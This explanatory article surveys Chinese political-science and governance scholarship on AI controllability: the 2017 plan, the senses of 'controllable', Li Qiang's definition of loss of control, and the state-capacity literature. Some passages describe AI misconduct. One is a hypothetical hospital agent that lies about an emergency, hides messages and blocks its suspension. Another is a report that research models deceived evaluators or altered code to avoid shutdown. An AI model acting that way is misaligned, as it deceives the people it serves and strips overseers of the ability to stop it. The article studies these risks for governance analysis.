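# Chinese political science and technology-governance scholarship on whether AI can be controlled

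## What is the debate, and who takes part in it?

Since 2017, Chinese scholars of politics, public administration, law, international relations and the philosophy of technology have debated whether artificial intelligence (AI) can remain under control, and under whose control. They ask whether people can keep an AI system within the purposes they gave it, and stop it if it departs from them. They also ask whether a government can keep the technology, and the companies that make it, within its rules. The answers to these two questions can differ. A company's system may do exactly what its engineers want while the company breaks the law, and a government may license every developer in the country but employ nobody who knows how to correct a system that has begun to pursue a different goal.

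### The basic terms

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that people intend. Chinese authors usually write "value alignment" (价值对齐). For example, suppose a city has an AI system draw up its bus timetable and tells it to reduce the number of late buses. If the system cancels the routes that usually run late, it has followed the instruction but defeated the city's purpose, which was to get people to work on time.

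*Scalable oversight* covers methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work is too extensive or difficult to check directly. If the system changes ten thousand departure times every night, no clerk can read them all. The city might have a second program pick out the suspicious changes and show a person only those, but how well this works depends on how well the second program picks them out.

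*State capacity* (国家能力) is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, for example to collect taxes or enforce rules. In the bus example, a transport ministry that has banned such cancellations needs this capacity to find the companies that still make them and force them to stop. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, an essay on China and AI, attributes the Chinese state's unusual capacity to a centralised and partly meritocratic bureaucracy, and adds that Chinese society has little to counterbalance it.

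*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify keeps changing. Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that a system departs from human purposes or that people can no longer stop it. Fears of this centre on frontier models because theirs is likely to be the first work that people become unable to check.

### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*), which was primarily a programme for growth. The State Council's English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), opened with the goal of making China a global centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

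The plan mentions control in its discussion of risk. The State Council named changes in employment, violations of privacy and challenges to international norms among the possible effects of AI, and undertook to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on a 2026 speech by Xi Jinping pointed out that "controllable" (可控, *kekong*) may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

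To put the phrase into practice, the plan called for China to have its first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, and its first AI laws and "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025. Regulators were to supervise algorithms from design to use and hold designers accountable. The State Council also gave scholars a role by calling for research on the legal, ethical and social issues of AI, an advisory committee on AI strategy, and support for think tanks.

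The same plan also describes AI as a means of control. The State Council expected AI to help maintain social stability by promptly detecting "group cognition and psychological changes". Scholars who cite the plan may therefore be writing about AI as a technology the state must restrain or as a tool it uses to govern, and many write about both.

The literature grew quickly after the plan. Lai (赖, 2022), in *人工智能治理研究的发展态势与展望*, a survey of research on AI governance, found that Chinese papers began to increase after 2016 and jumped in 2018. Zhu and Chu (朱 and 褚, 2024), in *Research Frontiers and Trends of Artificial Intelligence Research in China*, date the start of the growth to 2017 and the "explosion" to 2018. The plan is unlikely to be the only cause. English-language papers in Lai's survey also rose steeply from 2017. Jiang (2025), in *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, a master's thesis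 at the University of Helsinki, follows earlier research and traces the Chinese government's own effort to the Go program AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017.

### Disciplines and centres

Lai teaches public administration at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Lai's survey is the closest to a census of the field. It covers 2,824 papers published in Chinese core journals up to the end of 2021, found by searching for "artificial intelligence" together with "governance", "government", "policy", "law" or "public". Tsinghua University produced the most papers, and Renmin University of China, Wuhan University and Beijing Normal University were also near the top. Lai divides the work into studies of AI as a tool of government and studies of how to govern AI itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Governance*, a later survey of a decade of Chinese and foreign papers, divides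 the work the same way.

The twenty most frequent keywords in Lai's Chinese papers include "social governance", "data governance" and "risk governance", but not "controllable" or "loss of control". So the debate on control is a small part of a broad literature, much of which is about improving public services. The five journals that published the most papers include education journals and even a journal of agricultural engineering.

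The authors come overwhelmingly from outside computer science. In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, Zhu (2022) reviewed 262 articles on AI ethics and found only seven with an author from the hard sciences. Technical researchers also worry about control, but they often publish elsewhere, so a count of Chinese social-science journals misses that work. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, cites as an early example a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence and the technical means of controlling it, co-written by Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and director of a major AI laboratory.

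Western political scientists have had "remarkably little to say" about AI, according to *AI as Governance*, perhaps because its technical complexity put them off.

One of the two Tsinghua centres important to this debate is the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which the university approved in April 2020. Its dean is Xue Lan, a science policy scholar, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chairs its academic committee. The institute's stated aims include "intellectual support for China's active engagement" in global AI governance. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* notes that Xue also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. That committee drafted the governance principles that the Ministry of Science and Technology published in 2019.

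Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) approaches AI through national security. Xiao Qian and Zhu Rongsheng write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that CISS has studied the subject since 2018. It has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). One of I-AIIG's vice deans is also deputy director of CISS.

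In Shanghai, Fudan University opened its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The university's president leads it, according to Fudan University's *Fudan Just Launched the Global AI Governance Hub* (2025), and the municipal government supports it. The centre's website carries work such as Cai's *Cyberspace Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that AI cannot reason about norms and that its legitimacy in governing cyberspace still depends on people. Shanghai Jiao Tong University is stronger on the technical side. In Lai's tables, it ranks among the 25 institutions with the most English-language papers on AI, but not among the 25 with the most on AI governance.

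The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, contributes scholars of international politics and economics. Its world economics institute joined Fudan, Tongji, Wuhan and eleven other bodies in issuing the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024). The field is broad enough that the partners also include a police university, a university of political science and law, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. Participants can also meet through the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. No single authority directs all this activity. MERICS, a German institute for research on China, describes Chinese AI governance as the product of central and local governments, companies,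 academia and the public, with differing interests.

### Journals and money

Chinese academics search for one another's work in CNKI, a large commercial database, and judge journals partly by whether the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI) lists them. The June 2025 contents page of the Journal of Public Administration displays seven such index labels. The articles listed there cover school districts, the "agile" transformation of city government, and pensions for delivery riders. Public administration scholars who write about AI bring habits of thought from subjects like these.

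Much of the research funding is public, and authors usually declare it on the first page. Zhou, Xiong and Ye (2025), in *Research on the Data Governance Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge a major project of the National Social Science Fund whose title includes "new-generation artificial intelligence", a phrase from the name of the 2017 plan. Chen and Ye (2025), in *Shared Governance in China*, acknowledge a humanities grant from the Ministry of Education and research funds from a university. The National Natural Science Foundation, which funds technical research, also takes part in the debate. Three of its staff co-wrote *关于人工智能全球治理的分析* (Ge, Xie and colleagues [葛, 谢], 2025), an analysis of global AI governance in the foundation's own journal that recommends work on a global framework for value alignment.

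Two foreign organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the talks between CISS and Brookings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

### How to read the texts

A journal article usually presents its authors' own argument, within the limits of what editors will print, while a think-tank report presents the position of an institution, often one attached to a ministry. Arcesati and Creemers examine both kinds together in *Chinese Assessments of AI*. In a journal of international security, Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong argued that AI had become a tool of American hegemony and proposed regional organisations to counter it. CAICT's white paper on AI-generated content discussed applications in media and commerce at length before covering the risks. Creemers nevertheless saw a common pattern in such writing by experts close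 to the state, who describe the technology, weigh its benefits and dangers, and then prescribe what the authorities should do. Readers will often have to infer from the prescription whether an author believes AI can be controlled.

The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. Since the report presents the institution's position, the ranking is good evidence of what the think tank was ready to recommend, but readers can infer little from it about what the researchers privately expect.

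Signed newspaper pieces are shorter and written for the public, sometimes in another country. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition. In July 2026, Xue gave an interview to the Communist Party's own newspaper, *People's Daily*, which Pekingnology introduced to English readers. AI Safety in China cautions that a group of expert views from 2026 help shape the domestic debate but are not government policy, and the same is true of these newspaper pieces. An essay in a party journal such as *Qiushi*, which the party's Central Committee publishes, carries more political weight. It shows which ideas the party is willing to circulate under its own name, but less about how scholars arrived at them.

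Many authors begin an article, or its main recommendations, by quoting a leader. Lai's survey uses tables and keyword maps until its last part, which begins with two statements by Xi on using AI to improve governance. Lai then lists attitudes that hold officials back, including inflated expectations of AI and reluctance to let it process real data. The quotations place the work under an official policy, but the author may still have more to say, and the argument usually comes later in the text.

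Limits on publication are harder to allow for, because readers cannot see what has been left out. Chinese authorities keep strict controls on academia and the media, and The Ideas Letter describes intellectuals influencing policy through internal channels that outsiders cannot read. The articles in Zhu's review used Google as a cautionary example 41 times and Facebook 32 times, but ByteDance only eight times and Baidu five. They contained very little on facial recognition for state surveillance or on social credit systems. Zhu suggests that either scholars avoid domestic cases or journals filter them out, but does not decide between the two. Jiang found that Chinese authors wrote more about privacy and fairness after 2020 but used the term "human rights" less, possibly because it is politically sensitive. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, which draws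 on more than 60 sources, reports that mainland online media cover Western essays on AI safety seriously but often do not mention party control or rivalry with the United States.

Scholars do publish criticism, most easily when it concerns how a policy works. The Jamestown Foundation cites Xue's complaint that everyone encourages universities and companies to cooperate but the rules often prevent it, and a similar complaint in a Ministry of Education journal. When an author never asks whether the state might misuse AI, readers cannot tell from the article alone whether the author trusts the state or judged the question unpublishable.

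### The limits of the evidence

Many of the journals are behind CNKI's paywall. Readers outside subscribing libraries see only open-access papers, English abstracts, and whatever the centres and foreign translators put online, so authors with an international audience look more typical than they are. CNKI's own search results also change over time. Zhu ran the same search several times in 2021 and got 328 results, then 332, and many more the following January. A CNKI staff member explained that journals sometimes submit their articles late. Zhu also searched only for "AI ethics", which leaves out authors who write "governance" instead.

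Jiang's much larger search, covering 2015 to 2024, returned 2,339 Chinese papers. A language model sorted 844 of them by topic, and Jiang concluded that Chinese authors stress "uncontrollability" while authors in the European Union are losing interest in it. This count bears most directly on control, but it needs care because Jiang checked the model against only 78 hand-labelled papers from both regions. The model's results for Chinese social science after 2020, the group most relevant here, were among the worst. Lai's survey stops in 2021, before ChatGPT, and its wide search also included papers on robot path-planning. No one has counted how many Chinese scholars think people can or cannot control advanced AI.

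## What do "controllable" and "loss of control" mean in Chinese writing?

The Chinese adjective for "controllable", 可控, joins a character for "can" to one for "control". It doesn't specify who controls what, and Chinese authors use it in three senses. They may mean that no foreign power can cut off China's supply of a technology, that the authorities can inspect a product and trust it, or that people can direct an AI system and stop it. A model that Chinese engineers trained on Chinese chips could be controllable in the first sense and still deceive its operators. Counting the Chinese scholars who think AI is controllable would therefore require first establishing what each of them means by the word.

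### Supply chains, products and behaviour

The supply-chain sense usually appears in the phrase 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*). On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should master high-end chips and basic software and build AI hardware and software that are *zizhu kekong*. English translations differ. The Center for Strategic and International Studies uses "autonomous, controllable" in its translation, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025). The state news agency Xinhua uses "autonomously controllable" in the English version of its report, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

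DigiChina's editor explains that Xi's *zizhu* here clearly means free of problematic foreign dependence or interference. A reader who sees only the English might easily conclude that Xi wanted machines that act on their own but obey orders, because engineers use similar English to describe machines. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), for example, defines "autonomous control" as a machine's ability to make and carry out decisions without human intervention.

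安全可控 (*anquan kekong*), or "secure and controllable", describes a product. *Controllability Evaluation Index for Security of Information Technology Products* (Standardization Administration of the People's Republic of China, 2018), a national standard issued in September 2018, sets out how to score it. The standard aims to protect three user rights by barring suppliers from taking the user's data without permission, operating the product remotely without permission, or exploiting the user's dependence, for example by forcing an update or maliciously cutting off supply. Evaluators score how the supplier develops, supplies and maintains the product, and some failures reduce the total score to zero. A companion standard, *Controllability evaluation index for security of information technology products—Part 5* (2018), covers general-purpose computers.

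The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, reported that China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, required foreign suppliers to submit hardware and software for inspection. Chinese officials had to verify that these were "secure and controllable" before companies could deploy them.

In practice the supply-chain and product senses overlap. In November 2016 Zhao Zeliang, who ran the cybersecurity bureau of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, equated "indigenous and controllable" with "secure and trustworthy". He said the requirements covered only products for critical infrastructure that might affect national security, and that the government did not intend them as trade barriers. The industry still considered their scope extremely broad, according to *CAC Speaks About PRC Cybersecurity Law*, a note from USITO, which represents American technology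 companies in China. The 2018 standard also mixes the two senses, because it gives marks for continuity of supply. A foreign product that is fully open to inspection could lose marks if its maker might have to stop selling it to China.

Applied to behaviour, 可控 means that people can direct a system and stop it. The Chinese government used it this way in a 2022 working paper on lethal autonomous weapons, which CISS reproduces in its 2024 glossary. The government accepted highly autonomous weapons if they "always remain under human control" and people can intervene at any time. It listed five features of unacceptable ones: they are lethal, act without any human intervention during the mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human prediction. A weapon apparently has to have all five to be unacceptable. If so, a weapon that nobody can stop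 but that distinguishes between targets would be neither acceptable nor clearly unacceptable.

Even the behavioural sense can leave the controller unnamed. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international specification from ISO/IEC, explains how designers can make a system's state observable and arrange for someone to take over. It does not presuppose "who or what is in charge of the controlling", which could be a user, a company, a ministry or another program.

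In his 2025 speech, Xi called for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response "to ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of artificial intelligence", in CSIS's translation. Each sense of "controllability" would require different measures. If it refers to the supply chain, officials should monitor China's dependence on foreign technology, and a typical emergency would be a ban on chip exports to China. If it refers to products, they should look for services that leak data or publish forbidden content, and take them offline. If it refers to behaviour, they should look for systems that depart from their instructions, and the emergency response has to work even on a system that resists it.

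The supply-chain reading is the least likely, because Xi had already discussed chips under *zizhu kekong* and introduced this passage by citing the "unprecedented" risks of AI. It is harder to choose between the other two readings. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that studies AI safety in China, noted in DigiChina's forum that Xi did not name a particular technology or give a concrete scenario.

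### One word for safety and security

The word before 可控 in Xi's sentence, *anquan* (安全), is hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". English speakers often use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies. DigiChina translated 安全、可靠、可控 as "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018, and its editor noted in 2025 that either "safe" or "secure" is possible. A reader comparing an old translation with a new one might think that China's leaders had moved from security to safety, although the Chinese words were the same.

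Many translators render *anquan* as both "safety" and "security". The official English text of *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), refers to "safety and security risks". Others use a different word for each occurrence. The title of the final national standard for generative AI contains *anquan* twice, and the translation by CSET at Georgetown University, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, renders the first as "Cybersecurity" and the second as "Safety". Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), writing in English from a Chinese school of safety engineering, treat "security and safety" as one field, abbreviated SS, in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*.

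A title that contains *anquan* therefore gives little idea of what a document covers. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) presents a Chinese think tank's white paper on AI "security", but its passage on the term's meaning begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. An earlier version of the generative AI standard has "safety" in its English title. According to CSET, it names more than 30 risks, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement, and wrong answers about China's political system and history, which would breach censorship rules. The drafters also added an assessment of the hardware supply chain, which covers dependence on foreign chips.

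China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that this breadth has misled Western observers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on what the English version calls "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers broadly agree on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville, who wrote the article, replied that the companies probably understood *anquan* as the CAC does. Ten of the 17 had contributed to standards that the CAC released in March 2025, which list violations of "core socialist values" first among 31 risks.

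Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead described the government's work to preserve ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some but also praised the government.

Colville's evidence is strong on what a company must do before launching a chatbot in China, but weaker on what the signatories meant by the pledge. A company could censor answers about Uyghurs because the law requires it and also test for dangerous capabilities because its engineers worry about them. Three chatbots' answers to a political question cannot rule that out. Loss of control is also on the official agenda, despite the breadth of *anquan*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about it in the second version of the official framework.

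### Li Qiang's definition of loss of control

Li Qiang, director of the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, tried to define 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control") in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The entry is dated 28 December 2025, and CISS posted it in January 2026. The project grew out of the centre's talks with Brookings in Munich, where the two sides exchanged definitions of nine terms, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

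Li reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of loss of control for AI. People usually understand it as the opposite of control, so Li first defines control, using a general dictionary and a work on military command. Controlling something means keeping it within bounds, which requires being able to assess it clearly and accurately and to correct its course. For example, a driver needs both a clear windscreen and a working steering wheel, and loses control if either is missing.

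Li distinguishes two dimensions of loss of control. In the first, the thing cannot operate according to established rules or human intentions. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A factory robot that drops every tenth bottle has failed in the first way, even if a worker can switch it off. If the robot packs every bottle correctly but the off switch no longer works, people have lost control in the second way.

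To describe loss of control specifically in AI, Li cites the official framework's scenario of a system that becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. Li then defines an AI system as out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people are "unable to exercise effective oversight and intervention" over it. Either condition is enough, and the definition does not require self-awareness, a struggle for power or large-scale harm.

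Under the definition, Li lists two kinds of loss of control from other Chinese documents. In the first, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) departs from its intended behaviour because of a badly matched objective, poor resource management or gradual drift, with unpredictable physical effects. The second is that terrorists might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from a model. This second kind fits the definition awkwardly, because a model that explains a nerve agent to a terrorist has done what its user wanted, and its developer may still be able to switch it off. The failure is in the controls that keep such knowledge from dangerous people.

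The countermeasures, which Li takes from the official framework, also mix the senses of control. They include common principles for trustworthy AI, monitoring and emergency response, controls on how customers use AI, and regular tests by developers for signs that a model could escape control. They also include "guardrails", filters that block unwanted inputs and outputs so that the generated content stays controllable, compliant and safe. Such filters can help a company meet the CAC's content rules, but they do much less against an agent that pursues the wrong goal by means the filters' designers did not foresee.

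### Overall control and effective control

Li also borrows two tests from the law of state responsibility. Lawyers use them to decide whether a state that backs an armed group abroad has enough control over the group to be responsible for its acts. In Li's summary, a state has "overall control" (总体控制) of an organised armed group if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" (有效控制) concerns particular acts and requires proof that the state directly ordered them. Li suggests that both tests could apply to AI by analogy, with "the AI system" replacing the armed group.

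Li does not name the cases behind the tests. The effective control test comes from *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, and had helped to plan their operations. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed the abuses.

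Overall control comes from the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb whom the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted of war crimes. In 1999 the tribunal's appeals chamber ruled that the war in Bosnia was international because Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army. It did not require proof of specific orders. The judges were concerned that states could otherwise act through armed groups and then disown them. The International Court of Justice kept the stricter test for state responsibility when it ruled on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007, but it allowed that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international.

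Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to keep its pharmacy stocked. The hospital pays for the agent, gives it access to suppliers, and sets its budget and weekly plan. When insulin runs short, the agent invents a medical emergency to get the hospital's order moved up the queue. The hospital had overall control, since it equipped the agent and planned its work, but it did not have effective control as Li describes it, because nobody ordered the agent to lie.

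But nobody ordered the agent's honest purchases either. Hospitals would use such an agent because it does not need an order for each purchase. If control required direct orders, the agent would have been out of control from its first night, even if it had never done anything wrong. Overall control, by contrast, is too easy to establish. Suppose the agent also hid its messages and blocked the pharmacist's attempts to suspend it. The hospital would still be paying for the agent and planning its work, so it could pass the test even though it could no longer stop the agent. Under Li's own definition, this would be a loss of control.

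The analogy fails because judges use the two tests after an act to decide who is responsible for it, whereas the hospital needs to know whether it can prevent the next one. Responsibility also works differently when the group is a machine, because nobody can punish the agent the way the tribunal could imprison Tadić. If the hospital could escape blame by showing that it had given no order, it would have a reason to supervise the agent less.

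The court's original version of effective control is more useful here than Li's, because it covers control of an operation and does not always require an order for each act. The hospital could let the agent make routine purchases but require a pharmacist to approve any claim of an emergency. CISS's 2024 glossary similarly describes "meaningful human control" of weapons as people confirming the system's decisions at critical points, such as before a strike. The hospital would still have to know in advance which decisions are critical, and the agent might put its lie in a message that looks routine.

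### Comparison with a Western definition

"Loss of control" has also become a term in Western policy. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites its use in a Californian law, a bill in the United States Senate and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Q&A* (February 2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines it as models departing so far from authorised constraints that a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes".

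Li's definition requires either that the system departs from what people intended or that people can no longer effectively oversee it and intervene. IST's definition requires roughly both. Every case that meets IST's definition also meets Li's, because an operator who cannot prevent bad outcomes cannot intervene effectively, but some cases meet only Li's.

Suppose a library uses an AI system to sort returned books. A camera fails, and the system starts sending cookery books to the law shelves until a librarian notices and switches it off. The library lost control of the system by Li's definition, because the system was not doing what people intended, but not by IST's, because the librarian could stop the errors. The Chinese wording of Li's definition is slightly stricter than the English, with 不能 ("cannot") in place of "fails to", so a single misplaced book might not count as loss of control.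 The camera failure still would, because the system cannot sort correctly until someone repairs it.

Li's definition is also wider in a more useful way. If a system balanced a city's electricity supply perfectly, but in a way so fast and complicated that engineers could no longer check its decisions or take over from it, Li would already call this a loss of control. Under IST's definition, control would be lost only when the system departed from its constraints, and by then it might be too late to act.

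In practice, IST's researchers look beyond their own definition. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who co-wrote the underlying report, describes loss of control as a gradual erosion of human oversight that has already begun. Some models in research settings have deceived evaluators or changed code to avoid being shut down. Tkeshelashvili adds that people often dismiss such behaviour in commercial systems as "glitches". The report therefore sets out five levels of severity. At level 3 people can still reverse the situation, and at level 4 they may begin to lose that ability. The broken sorting system would be a poor reason for alarm, but a definition that excludes every reversible fault could also exclude the early signs these researchers want governments to watch for.

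The lack of an established Chinese definition also makes earlier work harder to interpret. The writers Jiang found stressing "uncontrollability" all wrote before Li, and some may have worried about unreliable products and others about machines that nobody can stop.

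## Why did political scientists begin with the power of the state?

Chinese scholars argued about how a government keeps control of a country long before anyone in China tried to define loss of control over AI. Some studied the state's ability to carry out its decisions. Others described how officials had come to govern through procedures and targets. Both groups had reason to take an interest in AI because it could give officials better information and firmer enforcement. The worry about control grew out of that prospect, because officials who rely on a system they cannot check may lose power to it or to the company that runs it.

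### State capacity

In 1993 Wang Shaoguang, a political scientist then at Yale, and Hu Angang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published a study of China's state capacity. They divided state capacity into four abilities: to raise revenue (*extraction*, 汲取), to guide the economy and society (*steering*, 调控), to win people's acceptance (*legitimation*, 合法化), and to impose decisions by force or the threat of it (*coercion*, 强制).

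Wang and Hu put extraction first, because a state that cannot raise money can do little else. China's government revenue had fallen from about 31 per cent of GDP in 1978 to about 12 per cent in 1993, and the provinces collected most of it. Wang and Hu warned that China could break up as Yugoslavia had. In November 1993 the party leadership decided to overhaul the division of revenue between Beijing and the provinces. The new system began in 1994 and aimed to secure adequate revenue for government, particularly the central government, according to *Into the Trap of Strengthening State Capacity* (2009).

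The fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe had made the power of the state an urgent question. Many scholars attributed the collapse to the revival of civil society, meaning groups independent of the state. In *From Revolution to Involution*, Wang objected that they had largely ignored whether the state could still govern. Wang made a similar case 25 years later in *改革开放、国家能力与经济发展*, based on a 2018 lecture, which argued that most attempts at economic reform and opening had failed and that the successful countries had usually strengthened the state first. That order of events does not prove that strong states caused the growth, and Wang added that state capacity alone was not enough to produce it.

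The concept of state capacity became so popular that it lost precision. In *国家能力：走出理论荒野* (2022), Tang Shiping, Gao Ling and colleagues complain that scholars use it like 万金油, a balm for every ailment, to explain all political and economic events. They propose a different list of capacities: coercion, extraction, service delivery, and a fourth that combines gathering information with leadership.

On this list, a government can become stronger by knowing more, and AI offered a way to do that. But neither list includes a limit on what the government may do with its strength, so a state that finds and jails its critics could score as well as one that taxes people fairly.

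### Governance by technology

In 2009 three sociologists, Qu Jingdong, Zhou Feizhou and Ying Xing, published *从总体支配到技术治理* ("From overall domination to governance by technology"), an account of thirty years of reform. They argued that before the reforms, the state held nearly all important resources and directed society as a whole. In their view, the reforms replaced this "overall domination" with "governance by technology" (技术治理), in which officials work through laws, standard procedures and measurable targets.

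For example, a county that once sent everyone into the hills to plant trees might now receive a budget, a target of 10,000 trees and an inspection form. This approach is more orderly and leaves people freer, but it also lets an official meet the target with seedlings that soon die.

"Technology" here mostly means paperwork. The Chinese word 技术 covers both techniques and technologies, so scholars could keep using the same phrase when computers and then AI entered government offices. They could also use it for the governance *of* technology, and *Artificial Intelligence: Relation, Risks and Transcendence between Technology and Technological Governance* is partly about how that relates to governance *by* technology. Some authors, including the philosopher Liu Yongmou, ask what limits should be placed on governance by technology.

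### AI as a means of governing

AI seemed to serve all four of Wang and Hu's capacities. A tax office could use it to detect false invoices, and a railway ministry could use it to forecast demand for trains. An online service that answers questions at midnight might make a government more popular, and facial recognition cameras help the police find people. *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* (Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, 2022) is mainly about the political dangers of AI, but it first lists the advantages for public administration. Zhang and Xu write that AI can identify what people need, simulate the effects of a decision, and track the results as they come in.

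Surveillance is the clearest example of what AI added to the state's power. China's Skynet (天网) network has 20 million cameras. In 2017, two writers in *People's Weekly* compared 50,000 cameras to 50,000 sleepless police officers who remember faces. Cameras alone cannot do this, because somebody has to watch the footage. According to *Tyranny of City Brain*, a critical study in English, AI removes the need for human watchers and makes possible a "smart authoritarianism" of precise control.

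More recent work extends the idea to ordinary government offices. In *人工智能赋能数字政府建设的安全风险及应对策略研究*, Kang Jingtao and Wang Tong (2024) expect large language models to become a basic part of the cloud systems that government departments run on. They see risks for the state, the government, society and individuals, and recommend reviews of AI systems and a clear chain of responsibility. *Characteristics and Approaches of National Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still treats AI mainly as a question of how the state should govern, and calls for institutions to lead the "collective action" of people and machines.

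### How the instrument gains power over its user

Suppose a city's food safety bureau has 20 inspectors for 6,000 restaurants. It buys a system from a delivery company to rank the restaurants by risk, using customers' complaints and delivery records. The inspectors visit the restaurants ranked riskiest and find more dirty kitchens than before, so the bureau stops drawing up its own lists. The older inspectors, who knew from memory which streets had the worst kitchens, retire.

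The bureau can no longer check the ranking, because its inspectors visit only the restaurants that the system rates as risky and never learn how many dirty kitchens it has missed. The company owns the delivery records and can raise the price of access every year. It could also move its best customers down the list, and the bureau would probably not notice. The bureau still has the legal power to cancel the contract, but then its inspectors would not know which restaurants to visit.

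By Li Qiang's definition, the bureau in this example has lost control because it can no longer oversee the system effectively. This can happen even if the system has no goals of its own and does exactly what the company wants.

Chinese authors call the result a technological Leviathan (技术利维坦). Hu Dengfeng, Wu Hao and Wang Jiayi (2025), in *Research on Government Adaptive Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, define it as a highly centralised, technology-driven power that is hard for others to restrain. In their account, technology begins as a tool of government and gradually becomes an autonomous force that reshapes the social order.

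The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who compared the state to a biblical sea monster in *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes thought that people who feared one another would agree to set up a ruler stronger than any of them, because only such a ruler could keep the peace. Most Chinese writing on the technological Leviathan instead treats the state as one of the monster's possible victims.

Hu Dengfeng and colleagues describe problems like the food safety bureau's. A large food-delivery platform used its riders' location data to improve its dispatching, but cited competition law when it refused to tell the traffic authorities which roads had the most accidents. Some local governments hired companies to manage public data. The companies restricted access and charged fees, so the governments had to pay for data that belonged to the public. In one unnamed city, such arrangements raised the cost of digital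 government by 42 per cent, according to a 2022 audit.

### Who holds the power?

Gao Qiqi, a political scientist then at East China University of Political Science and Law, adapted the name Leviathan for AI in his 2018 book *人工智能：驯服赛维坦* ("Artificial intelligence: taming the Saiweitan"). He replaced the first character of 利维坦, the Chinese for Leviathan, with 赛, which Chinese writers have used to transcribe both "science" and "cyber". People tame animals that are stronger than they are but can learn to obey, so the title suggests that AI is difficult but possible to control, though the metaphor is not evidence that AI can be tamed.

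Wang Lei's idea of uneven empowerment (参差赋权) better explains how power moves. Yuan Wei (2021), who organised the journal issue containing Wang's article, summarises the idea in an editor's note. Wang regards it as AI's basic pattern that it empowers people unequally, both during adoption and in the end result. A rich city, for example, can employ engineers to test a supplier's system, while a poor county that buys the same system has to take the supplier's word. *Relation, Risks and Transcendence* also traces the technological Leviathan to unequal effects on those who hold power. One of its remedies is for governments to train their own AI specialists, which would at least help the poor county.

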